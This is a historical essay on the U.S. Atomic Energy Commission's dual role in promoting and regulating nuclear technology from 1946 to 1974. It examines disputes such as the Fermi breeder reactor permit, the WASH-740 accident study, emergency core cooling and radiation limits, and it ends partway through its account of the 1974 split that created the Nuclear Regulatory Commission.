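# Separating Promotion from Safety Oversight in Government-Run Hazardous Programs

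## Why one agency came to build and police atomic energy

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the United States' nuclear program from 1947 until January 1975. It made the country's nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it was also responsible for starting a civilian nuclear power industry and keeping that industry safe. Congress came to think that one agency should not do both. In 1974 it abolished the AEC and gave civilian safety to a new licensing body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The officials who ran the weapons plants continued to judge the safety of their own work until 1988, when Congress created an outside advisory body to oversee them, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (the Board).

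Both reforms depend on the distinction between promotion and regulation. Promotion is a duty to develop, fund, operate or spread a technology. Regulation is the power to set binding safety rules, grant or refuse licenses, and penalize violations. Oversight is any outside scrutiny of safety, whether or not the overseer's decisions are binding, and regulation is its strongest form. The AEC did both promotion and regulation, and the people who combined them had better reasons than may be apparent in hindsight.

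### The 1946 Act

U.S. lawmakers argued for almost a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki over who should control atomic energy. *Controlling the Atom*, George Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker's 1984 history of early nuclear regulation, describes a struggle mostly between military and civilian control. Civilian control won, and Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which acknowledged that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society. The Act gave the whole field to a commission of five full-time members, whom the president appointed for staggered five-year terms. A general manager ran daily operations through four divisions: production, research, engineering and military application.

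The AEC's main task was to produce fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and to turn it into weapons as the armed forces required. Peaceful uses came second. Safety got a clause in Section 12, which authorized the AEC to set whatever standards it "may deem necessary or desirable" to protect health and guard against explosions. Offenhauer (2009), in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, points out that Congress left out any detail on how the AEC should go about this. (The NRC employed Mazuzan and Walker as historians, though they report that it placed no restrictions on them, and the Board commissioned Offenhauer's history from the Library of Congress. Both accounts therefore come from institutions that owe their existence to the later reforms.)

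Secrecy and government ownership also kept safety oversight inside the AEC. Under the Act, only the government could own fissionable material and the plants that made or used it, so the AEC had no private owners to license. Congress created a special class of secret, "restricted data", and required a security investigation of everyone who worked for the AEC or its contractors. An outside inspector would have needed a clearance, access to data that the AEC controlled, and training that few people could get anywhere else. So the AEC continued the practice of the Manhattan Project, the Army program that built the first bombs. The project's leaders had managed safety without outside supervision, relying on their scientists' advice and their contractors' industrial experience. This is usually called self-regulation, meaning that the body that runs the hazardous activity also sets and enforces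 its safety rules.

The AEC did little of the physical work itself. Private employees had made up about seven-eighths of the wartime workforce of 44,000, and the first commissioners kept relying on contractors, largely because hiring so many scientists and technicians directly would have caused long delays. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, Union Carbide ran the uranium plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. A small headquarters staff set policy. Managers in five field offices negotiated the contracts, and the general manager wanted to hear from them only about new and difficult policy questions or matters that affected the whole agency.

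Working through contractors weakened the AEC's control over safety. Its staff wrote safety orders into the contracts, but according to Offenhauer, contractors tended to treat the orders as goals to reach eventually. The AEC could in theory cancel the contract of a company that ignored them, but it depended on that company to make plutonium and had too few qualified people to inspect the work closely, let alone take it over.

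### The 1954 Act

By the early 1950s several utilities and chemical companies wanted to build power reactors, and officials worried that the Soviet Union or Britain would build them first. President Eisenhower asked Congress to loosen the law in February 1954 and signed a new Atomic Energy Act that August. The act let private companies own reactors, but the government kept title to the fuel.

Congress chose to control private owners through licensing. A lawyer for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had sole charge of the subject in Congress, copied the licensing provisions almost word for word from the Federal Communications Act of 1934. A company first needed a construction permit. Once it had built the plant as agreed, it could get a license to load fuel and operate. Its application had to contain enough data for the AEC to find that the plant would give "adequate protection" to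 public health and safety, a standard that no law has ever defined numerically. Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion of the dangers in the legislative history. Congress left the specifics to the AEC and seems to have had few doubts that the agency could manage them.

None of this licensing applied to the weapons plants. The government owned them, and Congress saw no need to change how the AEC supervised its own property.

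### The case for keeping both duties together

In 1954, members of the Joint Committee considered creating two agencies but rejected the idea for practical reasons. Few people understood reactors, and both agencies would have drawn on the same small group. The technology was so new that a separate developer and regulator might have worked at cross-purposes and hindered the industry before it got started. To the members, a conflict of interest within one agency seemed a smaller problem.

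A shortage of engineers justifies a single agency only until universities have trained enough of them. Two other arguments still apply after that. The people who design and run a hazardous plant know best where it is likely to fail, and outsiders learn this late and second-hand. Someone also has to weigh the risk of an accident against the benefit of having the reactor or the bomb at all, and if one body is responsible only for accidents and another only for output, nobody is responsible for that balance. The AEC's commissioners saw weighing the two as their own job. From 1947 they had a Reactor Safeguard Committee of prominent experts under the physicist Edward Teller, but they never asked it to weigh hazards against the needs of the program, because they held that they could not delegate that judgment.

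The early record gives this view some support. Teller's committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and show that their safety devices would prevent it. The committee then tried to think of a worse one, and if it succeeded, it judged the designers' analysis inadequate. According to Mazuzan and Walker, no major industry had tried to foresee its accidents this way before. They also credit the Manhattan Project, which had its own Health Division, with a remarkable safety record, although two researchers died of acute radiation doses after accidents in 1945 and 1946. Insiders can clearly take safety seriously, but it is harder to know what they do when a safety finding would stop something their agency badly wants.

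### How a double duty can bend a judgment

Suppose a reviewer inside such an agency concludes that a new reactor needs another year of tests. The reviewer reports this to superiors who also have to deliver the reactor.

Congress ranked the AEC's goals, with defense as the "paramount objective". It told the agency to encourage wide participation in peaceful atomic energy "to the maximum extent consistent with" national defense and public health and safety. Both phrases remain in the U.S. Code (2023). Read literally, the second makes safety a limit on promotion, but the AEC decided where that limit lay. For research and demonstration reactors, Congress instructed it to regulate as little as safety allowed. Commissioner Willard Libby told his colleagues in early 1955 that the great hazard was that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". People in an agency can see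 when an extra year of tests delays a project, but they can't see an accident that the tests prevented.

The money for the tests also comes out of the same budget as the reactor. About 70 percent of the AEC's spending in its first fifteen years went to weapons development. The AEC's staff for evaluating reactor hazards began in 1955 with one reactor engineer, one reactor physicist and two secretaries. It had fourteen professionals within about a year, so the AEC did respond to the workload, but the commissioners decided how much to spare for the safety staff.

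Reviewers who keep saying no may also hurt their careers if the same managers hand out assignments in both promotion and safety, because they are making trouble for future bosses. Teller recalled that friends called his group the Committee for Reactor Prevention and teased him about working in the AEC's "Brake Department". Such teasing is easier for a famous physicist to ignore than for a junior engineer. The AEC made the problem worse by putting licensing into a new Division of Civilian Application, which also helped companies that wanted to enter the field. One of the division's two deputy directors worked mainly on promotion. The other, C. Rogers McCullough, handled hazards while on leave from Monsanto, a chemical company that had offered in 1950 to build reactors at its own expense. He also continued to chair the expert committee that reviewed his staff's work, which made some of its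 members uncomfortable. McCullough had an excellent reputation on reactor safety, but the field was so small that even the best people had ties on several sides.

A safety finding needs evidence, and the agency decides which studies to pay for. If it never funds research on a hazard, it can truthfully report that it knows of no evidence of that hazard. The AEC owned the main laboratories and also had influence over outside bodies. The National Committee on Radiation Protection, an informal group of experts whose recommended exposure limits affected AEC operations, accepted AEC money for travel. When the AEC heard that the group might lower its limit for workers, it pressed for advance notice and got it. The group could still refuse AEC requests. In 1947 the AEC asked to check an X-ray handbook for secrets before publication, and the experts replied that X-rays were outside its jurisdiction.

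An agency can also limit outside pressure by controlling information, because outsiders can't act on findings they never see. In the 1950s the public began to worry about fallout, the radioactive debris from bomb tests. The AEC sponsored important research on it and published a great deal. But according to Mazuzan and Walker, the AEC consistently interpreted uncertain data in the most benign way and left its critics to announce many of the worrying results. Most scientists agreed that existing radiation levels from the tests were fairly insignificant, so the AEC may have been roughly right about the danger at the time, but its handling of the research still damaged its credibility.

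Finally, a finding about a new reactor may apply to old ones. Teller's committee accepted the military's early large reactors without containment, the sealed structure that keeps radioactive material in if a reactor fails, and relied on remote sites and filtered ventilation instead. The committee's successor later called for containment at commercial plants. Remoteness did provide real protection, so the difference can be explained without assuming a conflict of interest. Still, an agency that owns reactors of the older design will be slow to ask whether the stricter rule should apply everywhere, because applying it would condemn the agency's own plants.

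All of these pressures can exist without anyone acting in bad faith. The evidence for them comes from the history of a single agency, and it is much stronger for their existence than for how often they changed a decision.

### Three ways to separate

Separation means giving promotion and safety judgment to different bodies, which can be separate staffs within one agency. In 1961 the AEC separated its regulatory work from its operating divisions and put it under a director of regulation who reported directly to the commissioners. The commissioners still headed both promotion and regulation.

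In an advisory separation, a separate body makes recommendations and the operating agency decides whether to follow them. The Board works this way. The Secretary of Energy, whose department now runs the weapons plants, must answer its formal recommendations but may reject them. The duty to answer still has some value. The AEC had no such duty in 1948, when a safety panel warned it that its methods of disposing of radioactive waste would present "the gravest of problems" if continued for decades.

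Regulatory separation gives the outside body the power to make binding decisions. The NRC can refuse a license, and a utility cannot run a reactor without one.

### Five questions and four measures

The name of an arrangement says little about how strong a particular body is. Five questions get further:

- Who appoints its heads, and who can remove them?
- Who pays for it?
- Can it compel information?
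- Can it stop the activity, or attach conditions to it?
- Does it publish what it finds?

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which lasted from 1946 to 1977, oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for Congress. Its eighteen members, nine from each chamber, did not depend on the AEC for their seats. The committee could appoint its own staff, and the law required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". It could not shut down a reactor, but it had jurisdiction over every bill on atomic energy, including the AEC's budget authorizations, and it advised the Senate on nominees to the commission. It held public hearings and published studies, although most of the work it oversaw was secret until 1954.

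Judged by those answers, the Joint Committee was a formidable overseer. It also championed commercial nuclear power, as Offenhauer notes. At hearings in early 1955, its members repeatedly urged the AEC to keep licensing simple and quick to encourage private companies. An overseer can be fully independent of an agency and still share its goals. The five questions don't cover this possibility, so reviewers also have to check the overseer's own mandate and conduct.

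The success of a separation can be measured in four ways. The first is safety, meaning the accidents, releases and radiation doses that followed. The second is independence, meaning whether the oversight body rules against the program when the evidence warrants it, and whether the ruling stands. The third is public trust, meaning whether people outside believe what the body tells them. The fourth is the burden on the program in money, delay and lost output. Results on these measures can differ. The AEC, for example, lost public trust over fallout even though most scientists then thought the risk was small.

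Safety results matter most and are the hardest to interpret. Teller remarked that reactor engineers had to run their trials on paper because real errors could be catastrophic, and anyone who tries to evaluate a regulator faces the same difficulty. Severe accidents are so rare that a decade without one is weak evidence of good regulation, so evaluators have to rely more on smaller signs such as violations, near misses and overdue repairs.

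## How promotion affected reactor safety decisions, 1954–1974

Critics of the AEC came to argue that it let its wish to build a nuclear industry decide questions it should have settled on safety grounds. But inexperience and a small staff could also explain questionable decisions. Nobody in the 1950s had run a large power reactor for long, so the engineers were often guessing. In 1960 thirteen engineers and two physicists did the AEC's technical reviews of reactors, with one or two people on each application, although Mazuzan and Walker consider that enough for the applications then coming in. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), a history of reactor regulation from 1963 to 1971, treats the effect of the AEC's conflict of interest as an open question. Four disputes left enough of a record to try to answer it.

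### The Fermi breeder reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of firms led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison, applied for a permit to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about thirty miles from Detroit. The reactor, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, which makes more fissionable material than it uses. It was designed to be cooled by liquid sodium instead of water. Two months earlier, the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho, EBR-I, had partly melted during a test. Its chain reaction had sped up as the core got hotter. Heat slows the reaction in a stable reactor, but if heat speeds it up, the power can rise too fast for operators to respond.

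The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the design on 3 June 1956 and sent in their advice three days later. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the committee knew of no calculation that showed the reactor to be unsafe, but it had too little information to give assurance that the company could run it at that site "without public hazard". The members wanted proof that heat would slow the reaction in the new design, and evidence that the containment would survive a core melt and that falling pieces of melted fuel could not come together and restart the chain reaction. If experiments couldn't supply this, they wanted the AEC to convert its next test reactor, EBR-II, into a true prototype. They could not say that even a larger research program would provide the answers before the company's planned start-up in 1959 or 1960.

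The experts agreed on the letter, but their confidence in the proposed experiments varied. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the subcommittee on fast reactors, put his at about 95 percent and reported that some colleagues were as low as 50. He still wanted a prototype, because new technology always brings surprises, and many of them start in "matters of apparently trivial detail". The advisers did not claim a veto; Brooks thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and let the commissioners decide how much risk the national program was worth.

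Harold Price, whose division handled licensing, had to reconcile this advice with his staff's greater optimism. The company had meanwhile added many of the recommended tests to its application. Price's staff accepted the committee's list of open problems but expected the company to solve them in time. They recommended a construction permit on the condition that the company solve the problems before it received an operating license.

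The commissioners approved the permit on 1 August by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied on safety. He supported this one because the chances of solving the problems looked very good and because waiting "might delay a very important program". Thomas Murray voted no after McCullough, the advisers' chairman, told him that the advice he had given still reflected his views. Murray asked for the press release to mention the split vote, but his colleagues refused. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told a House subcommittee in June, before he voted on the permit, that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. A week after the vote, McCullough told his committee that he did not think the AEC had gone against its advice.

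The AEC also tried to keep the advice private. After Murray read the conclusions aloud to the House subcommittee, Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, demanded the full text. The AEC sent it but asked him to keep it confidential, and he returned it. When the governor of Michigan asked for a copy, the AEC refused. It released the letter in October, two months after issuing the permit. Price, who ran the safety reviews, was one of the firmest opponents of release, so this was not simply a case of promoters silencing the safety staff. He believed that experts would be less candid in public and that outsiders would misread a single document from a long negotiation.

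Anderson retaliated by attaching amendments to the Price-Anderson bill, which the AEC and the industry badly wanted. Under the bill, the government would pay up to $500 million for damage from a reactor accident beyond what private insurers would cover. General Electric told Congress it would stop work on a large reactor near Chicago without such a law. The AEC accepted Anderson's amendments to get the rest of the bill. The 1957 act gave the safeguards committee permanent legal status, required it to report publicly on every power reactor, and required a public hearing on each application. Representative Chet Holifield also wanted an adverse report from the committee to block a license, but the House voted down his amendment.

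The new openness produced less than Anderson had hoped. The committee's public reports became short, bland letters that hid the differences among ten to fifteen experts. The hearings were also uneventful. Applicants settled their disagreements with the AEC's staff in private beforehand, and no member of the public contested a new reactor application between September 1957 and the summer of 1962.

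Three labor unions had challenged the Fermi reactor's permit before the new law took effect. They worried about safety, but they also favored publicly owned power over private utilities, and Anderson had suggested to the auto workers' leader that his union intervene. In 1960 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the AEC needed a firm finding of safety before construction began. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling seven to two in June 1961, holding that the AEC could wait until the operating license to make its definitive finding. It did not consider whether the reactor was safe. Justice William O. Douglas objected in dissent that once a company had spent millions on a plant, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". Archibald Cox, who argued the government's side, had told Anderson that the courts' role was limited and that if the AEC misjudged a reactor's safety, nobody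 else could correct the mistake.

On 5 October 1966, as operators were raising the reactor's power, a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium, and fuel in two of the core's assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down. Nobody was hurt, and no abnormal amount of radioactivity escaped. The zirconium came from a safety feature that engineers had added late in the design to deal with melted fuel. Restarting the reactor took almost four years, and the company gave up on it in 1972. The loose zirconium is a very good example of Brooks's point about trivial details. But the damage stayed inside the reactor vessel, which gives some support to the staff's more relaxed view of the consequences.

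Good physicists disagreed about this reactor because of technical uncertainty, but that uncertainty does not explain why the AEC decided in favor of building. Vance's stated reason was the program, and a body with no program to advance would not have had that reason. It might still have granted the permit, since the law allowed a two-step license and the reviewers honestly expected the problems to be solved. Staffing also mattered, though less because of numbers than because Price's division could do no research of its own and depended for most of its data on the company, the part-time advisers and the AEC's own reactor developers. Mazuzan and Walker conclude that the AEC's handling of the case suggested that it was "overzealous in pursuing its promotional functions" and did much to start its credibility problem. The record fits that charge better than the more serious charge of recklessness,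 which Holifield made at the time.

### WASH-740 and its unpublished update

The debate over accident insurance also raised the question of how bad an accident could be. In July 1956 Anderson asked the AEC for a proper estimate. Price and his deputy planned a study, and the engineer Kenneth Downes led the work at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which a group of universities ran for the AEC. The report went to Congress in March 1957 and is still known by its document number, WASH-740.

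Downes's team imagined a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts of electrical output, about thirty miles from a large city. It had run for 180 days, long enough for the fuel to build up nearly its full stock of fission products, the radioactive fragments left by splitting atoms. The team considered three accidents. In the mildest, the containment held everything in. In the second, the radioactive gases and iodine escaped along with one percent of the strontium. In the worst, half of all the fission products went into the air. The results depended heavily on the weather and particle size. For the worst accident, they ranged from zero to 3,400 deaths, zero to 43,000 injuries, and $500,000 to about $7 billion in property damage. The highest damage estimate was fourteen times the limit on the government's liability under the Price-Anderson Act.

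Downes's team had much less evidence about the odds of a major release. Reactors had had a very good safety record since 1942, but there had been too few of them to support a statistic. Nor could anyone assign each part a dependable probability of failure and combine the results. That left expert opinion, and many experts refused to give a figure. Those who did put the chance of a major release between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The team warned that such numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

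WASH-740, the Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 study of reactor accidents, illustrated the risk with the most pessimistic estimate, a one in 100,000 chance of a major accident per reactor each year. With 100 reactors, a major accident would happen about once in a thousand years. If each accident killed 3,000 people, the average would be three deaths a year. In a country of roughly 170 million people, a given person's chance of dying this way would be about one in fifty million a year, compared with one in 5,000 for a car accident. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimated chance of an accident could have been wrong by a factor of a thousand, and nobody knew in which direction.

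The AEC published all of this, which is evidence that it did not always hide bad news. Publication also served its interests, since Strauss told the Joint Committee that the study showed both that a disaster was very unlikely and that Congress should pass the insurance law. But Holifield used the same figures to argue that reactors belonged on isolated sites.

In 1964, with the insurance law due for an extension, the AEC asked Brookhaven to update the study. Utilities were by then planning reactors of around 1,000 megawatts, five to ten times as large as the one in the original study, with correspondingly more radioactive material. The new calculations put the worst case at about 45,000 deaths. The AEC had hoped that a better estimate of the odds would offset the larger consequences, but the analysts could not produce a convincing one. The AEC decided not to publish the update. In June 1965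 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the Joint Committee that a severe accident was even less likely than before but could do more damage, without giving the figures. The AEC kept the drafts in its files until 1973, when critics threatened to sue for them under the Freedom of Information Act.

The AEC didn't publish the 1965 estimate of a worst-case accident because a large number was no longer useful. A large number had helped win a law that the industry needed in 1957, but by 1965 it could only frighten people who lived near proposed sites. The decision is usually defended on the grounds that the worst case assumed the failure of every safety barrier and that newspapers would have printed the number without the assumption. That fear was reasonable, but uncertainty alone can't explain the decision, because the AEC had published the 1957 study, which rested on similar assumptions and equally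 poor estimates of the odds. Thin staffing can't explain it either, because Brookhaven had already done the work.

I would be wrong to pin this entirely on the promoters, however, as a separate regulator would be embarrassed too.

Clifford Beck, who chaired the AEC's steering committee for the update, was a senior member of Price's regulatory staff. Regulators are reluctant to publish estimates of how many people a plant they have approved might kill.

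### A director of regulation

By the time of the update, Price's staff was formally no longer under the AEC's developers. Anderson had suggested two separate agencies in 1956, during the Fermi dispute. Price and the AEC's general counsel, William Mitchell, studied the idea and advised against it. They repeated the argument about scarce engineers and added that good people would not join an agency cut off from the AEC's laboratories. The commissioners agreed, and Price kept reporting to the general manager, who also ran weapons production and reactor development.

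Loren Olson, a commissioner who had earlier been general counsel, reopened the subject in a report finished in early 1961. He counted thirteen officers reporting to the general manager and concluded that regulation could not get the informed attention it needed. He also thought it wrong in principle for officials with promotional duties to supervise regulators. The general manager, A. R. Luedecke, objected that the change was premature and would create duplicate staffs and red tape. The commissioners sided with Olson, and in March 1961 Price became director of regulation, in charge of licensing, inspection, and health and safety, and reporting directly to the commissioners. Mazuzan and Walker point out that the commissioners also feared the Joint Committee would otherwise impose a more drastic change, perhaps even a split, a motive Olson left out of his report.

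Some critics thought that promotion and regulation had to be split between separate agencies. William Berman and Lee Hydeman, two former AEC lawyers, recommended this in a year-long study from the University of Michigan Law School, published in the same month. Asked about it at a press conference, President Kennedy replied that development and regulation were in "fair balance". The Joint Committee's staff found the proposal too extreme for such a young technology, and few of the thirty-three executives, professors and officials who sent the committee their views supported it.

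The Joint Committee's staff complained instead that no technically qualified body checked the regulatory staff's work. The official who presided over license hearings was a lawyer, and the rules barred him from consulting the AEC's experts in private. The committee's staff proposed a full-time board of three, appointed by the president, with the final say on licenses. In 1962, after long bargaining, Congress authorized boards with two technical members each, but the AEC's commissioners would appoint the boards and could overrule them. The regulators also gained some physical distance in June 1963, when they moved from the AEC's headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to an office building in Bethesda.

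None of these changes reached the commissioners, who still headed both regulation and promotion. Walker notes that weapons and the promotion of nuclear power took most of the AEC's attention and resources. Seaborg, who chaired the commission from 1961 to 1971, was sincerely enthusiastic about nuclear power. In a 1971 book with the writer William Corliss, he predicted that it would soon be "so cheap and so abundant" that it would transform the poorer parts of the world. His regulators therefore had to report bad news to a chairman who was publicly optimistic about the technology, though this does not prove that he overruled them. They also had no laboratories and no control over the AEC's main safety research budget, and these limits turned out to matter more than whom they reported to.

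### Emergency core cooling

Most American power reactors use ordinary water under high pressure to cool the fuel. If a large pipe breaks, the water flashes into steam and rushes out within seconds. The chain reaction then stops, because it needs the water to slow down its neutrons. But the fission products in the fuel keep giving off heat, at first about 7 percent of full power. In a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, that is about 200 megawatts, and there is no water left to carry it away. The metal tubes around the fuel soon get hot enough to react with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat, and eventually the fuel melts.

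Emergency cooling systems are supposed to keep a reactor core from melting by flooding it with water. When pressure in the reactor drops, compressed gas automatically pushes water in from tanks, and pumps then add more. For years engineers treated these systems as a backup because they expected the containment building to hold even if the core melted. In 1967 an AEC task force led by William Ergen of the Oak Ridge laboratory concluded that containment could not be counted on in the new, larger reactors, since a molten core might breach the building. Public safety now depended heavily on getting water into the core in time, and nobody had tested this on a full-sized reactor.

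In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho tested emergency cooling after a pipe break, using a small model with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Steam held back the emergency water, most of which ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The reactor manufacturers replied that the water would behave differently in a real plant, which is much larger than the model and has several cooling loops instead of one. They were right that the tests did not show that real systems would fail, but the computer programs used to demonstrate the safety of those systems had not predicted the result.

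The AEC kept licensing reactors while it responded to the problem. In June 1971 it issued interim rules requiring manufacturers to show, with approved calculations, that the metal tubes would stay below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit. Citizens' groups attacked these rules in one license hearing after another, so the AEC called a single national hearing, which ran from January 1972 to the summer of 1973. The physicist Henry Kendall and the economist Daniel Ford led the opposition for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group from Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under questioning, experts from the AEC's own laboratories said they doubted the calculations behind the rules. In December 1973 the AEC lowered the limit to 2,200 degrees and added limits on how far the metal could corrode.

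Technical uncertainty explains much of this dispute, because nobody could responsibly break a pipe in a working power plant to see what happened. The uncertainty lasted as long as it did partly because Milton Shaw, the head of the AEC's reactor development division, controlled the safety research money, and his main task was to build a new breeder reactor. The regulators could ask him for tests of water-cooled reactors but could not order them. The most important experiment, a small working reactor in Idaho designed for a deliberate loss of coolant, had been in planning since the early 1960s but did not run its first such test with nuclear fuel until December 1978.

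Shaw's defenders could say that the test reactor took so long because it was hard to build and he insisted on high engineering standards. Still, the double duty explains more in this dispute than in the other three. An official judged on his progress with one kind of reactor decided how much to spend looking for faults in another. The AEC seems to have seen the problem, since its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research from Shaw to a separate division in 1973. When researchers finally caused a loss of coolant in the Idaho reactor, the emergency water reached the core and the fuel stayed cooler than the official calculations had predicted. The AEC's optimism was roughly correct, but it had no good way of knowing that in 1971.

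### The radiation limits

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin studied the health effects of radiation at the Livermore laboratory in California, which the University of California ran under an Atomic Energy Commission contract, mainly to design nuclear weapons. In October 1969 they argued publicly that the permitted dose for the general population, an average of 170 millirem a year on top of natural and medical radiation, was far too high. They calculated that if every American received that much, about 17,000 more people would get cancer each year. They soon raised the estimate and called for cutting the limit by 90 percent.

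The calculation assumed that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, however small the dose. Researchers had no direct evidence at such low levels, so they had to extrapolate from people who had received much higher doses, such as the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AEC officials objected that Gofman and Tamplin overstated the risk and that their premise was unrealistic, because nuclear plants exposed their neighbors to a small fraction of the limit. Gofman and Tamplin answered that if the industry didn't need the higher limit, the AEC should be able to lower it easily. The AEC in effect conceded the point. By the start of 1971 it required plants to keep their releases "as low as practicable", and later that year it proposed design targets for water-cooled reactors of about 5 millirem a year for people living nearby.

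In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that exposing the whole population to the full 170 millirem allowed would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely around 6,000. The committee judged the limit unnecessarily high. Its estimate was well below Gofman and Tamplin's later figures, but much closer to them than to the view that the limit posed no serious risk.

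The AEC's dual role as promoter and regulator explains less about the original radiation limit than Gofman and Tamplin's supporters tended to assume. The limit followed guidance from the Federal Radiation Council, a body of cabinet officers and agency heads that had drawn on advice from independent radiation experts, and most specialists accepted it. The AEC's defensiveness is easier to trace to its interest in the industry's reputation. Livermore cut Tamplin's group from about a dozen people to one, and Gofman lost his AEC research money and left the laboratory in 1973. Both men saw this as punishment. The laboratory's managers denied it, and budgets were shrinking elsewhere too, so the motive remains in dispute. Still, any scientist at Livermore could see that the agency paying for research on radiation risks also had reactors to promote.

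In December 1970, President Nixon transferred authority to set general radiation limits for the environment from the AEC to the new Environmental Protection Agency. The AEC remained responsible for enforcing those limits at the plants it licensed.

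## The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974

### Calvert Cliffs and a new chairman

In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled against the AEC in a case about a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh environmental damage before approving a project. But the AEC's licensing boards considered harm other than radiation, such as damage from a plant's heated discharge water, only if somebody raised it at the hearing, and they accepted other agencies' certificates on water quality. The court held that the AEC had to weigh these harms itself.

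According to Walker, the AEC had taken the narrow view largely because a broader one would have complicated and slowed licensing. The ruling then virtually halted licensing while the AEC rewrote its rules. The law was new and loosely worded, and a narrow reading was not absurd. But the case involved much less technical uncertainty than the disputes over reactor design, so the AEC's choice is harder to explain without considering its wish to see plants built.

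James Schlesinger, an economist from the White House budget office, replaced Seaborg as chairman a month later. He accepted the ruling, and in October he told an industry meeting that the AEC should act as a referee and leave companies to solve their own commercial problems. He and another new commissioner, William Doub, thought the regulatory program was in disarray. Harold Price, who had run it since 1961, announced that month that he was leaving. The AEC called his departure voluntary, but Walker thinks both men clearly wanted him out. In 1972 Schlesinger merged seven regulatory divisions into three and put a former director of the Bureau of Mines in charge of licensing. He left in January 1973 to run the Central Intelligence Agency. Dixy Lee Ray, the marine biologist who gave safety research its own division, succeeded him.

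The AEC's spending on regulation rose from $9 million in fiscal year 1969 to $54 million in 1974, while the number of nuclear plants built, ordered or planned rose from 104 to 247. Its defenders could have cited the higher spending and Schlesinger's reforms as proof that it was reforming itself. But regulation still got only 14 percent of the AEC's combined spending on regulation and civilian reactor development, and the reforms depended heavily on Schlesinger, who stayed for about seventeen months.

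### How the bill passed

President Nixon's first plan would have left the AEC largely in place. In March 1971 he asked Congress to create a Department of Natural Resources, one of four new departments that would replace seven old ones. The new department would have taken over policy and funding for the AEC's energy research. The Senate committee that held hearings on the proposal never sent it to the floor.

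On 29 June 1973 Nixon tried again, this time proposing to break up the AEC. Its research and operating programs would go to an Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), along with most of the government's other energy research. Its regulators would form a separate Nuclear Energy Commission. The same package included a revised plan for a natural resources department, which was far more controversial.

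In October Arab oil producers cut off shipments to the United States. On 7 November Nixon went on television to ask Congress to consider the proposed energy research agency separately, and eight days later Chet Holifield introduced the bill in the House. Holifield, a veteran of the Joint Committee and one of nuclear power's strongest supporters, also chaired the House Government Operations Committee. The House passed his bill on 19 December by 355 votes to 25.

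The Senate took eight months longer. Abraham Ribicoff's subcommittee approved its version 5–0 in April 1974, and the full Government Operations Committee followed 10–0 in May. Environmental groups had told the senators that ERDA would favor nuclear power and that the new regulator might be too weak, and the committee recalled Ray to respond. The Senate passed its version on 15 August, six days after Nixon resigned. Negotiators reconciled the House and Senate bills by 8 October. The House approved the compromise 372–1 on 9 October, the Senate approved it the next day, and President Ford signed it on 11 October.

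By then hardly anyone in government was defending the AEC. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a file advising Ford on whether to sign, records no objection from any of the fourteen agencies consulted, and the AEC itself recommended approval.

### Conflict of duties or energy crisis?

Both motives appear throughout the record. An Army engineer who worked at the AEC at the time recalls both in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He also says he is not sure he fully understands the story "to this day".

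Nixon proposed splitting the AEC four months before the embargo, so the embargo cannot have caused the proposal. The wish to bring energy research together also predated the embargo, but the 1971 plan it produced did not separate promotion from safety oversight. This suggests that something else, presumably Calvert Cliffs and the hearings on emergency cooling, persuaded the administration to add the split in 1973.

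The Senate Committee on Government Operations gave a less flattering explanation in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), attributing the differences between the two plans to the growing importance of energy research and the wish to make the best use of the AEC's existing facilities. The AEC had the laboratories and engineers, so it was the obvious core for an agency covering every kind of energy. That left the AEC's regulators, and it made little sense to put them in an agency that was also supposed to develop coal and solar power.

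The administration's original bill supports this reading. The committee noted that the bill would simply have renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission and kept the regulatory staff's organization intact. The sitting AEC commissioners would have moved to the new commission without a new Senate vote, and the commission would have had no research staff of its own. If the administration had cared mainly about ending a conflict of interest, it would probably have given more thought to the commission that was supposed to end it.

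Congress cared more about the conflict between promotion and safety, but it also put energy first. The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* opens its declaration of purpose with the need to develop "all energy sources", and only later finds that separating the licensing work is in the public interest. The budget office's memo to President Ford likewise listed separation second among three purposes and called it "a reform long sought by many groups".

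The energy motive therefore seems to explain why the AEC ended when it did. People had proposed splitting it since 1956, but no bill had passed either chamber until this one, which passed the House five weeks after Holifield introduced it. The conflict of duties better explains the kind of regulator that emerged, since the Senate committee rewrote the part of the bill that created it. The lopsided votes don't show which motive mattered more, because members voted on the whole package. Congress might have split the AEC within a few years anyway. By 1971, as Walker describes, critics were accusing it of neglecting safety while the industry complained of unreasonable demands, and an agency with so little support may not have lasted long.

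### What went where

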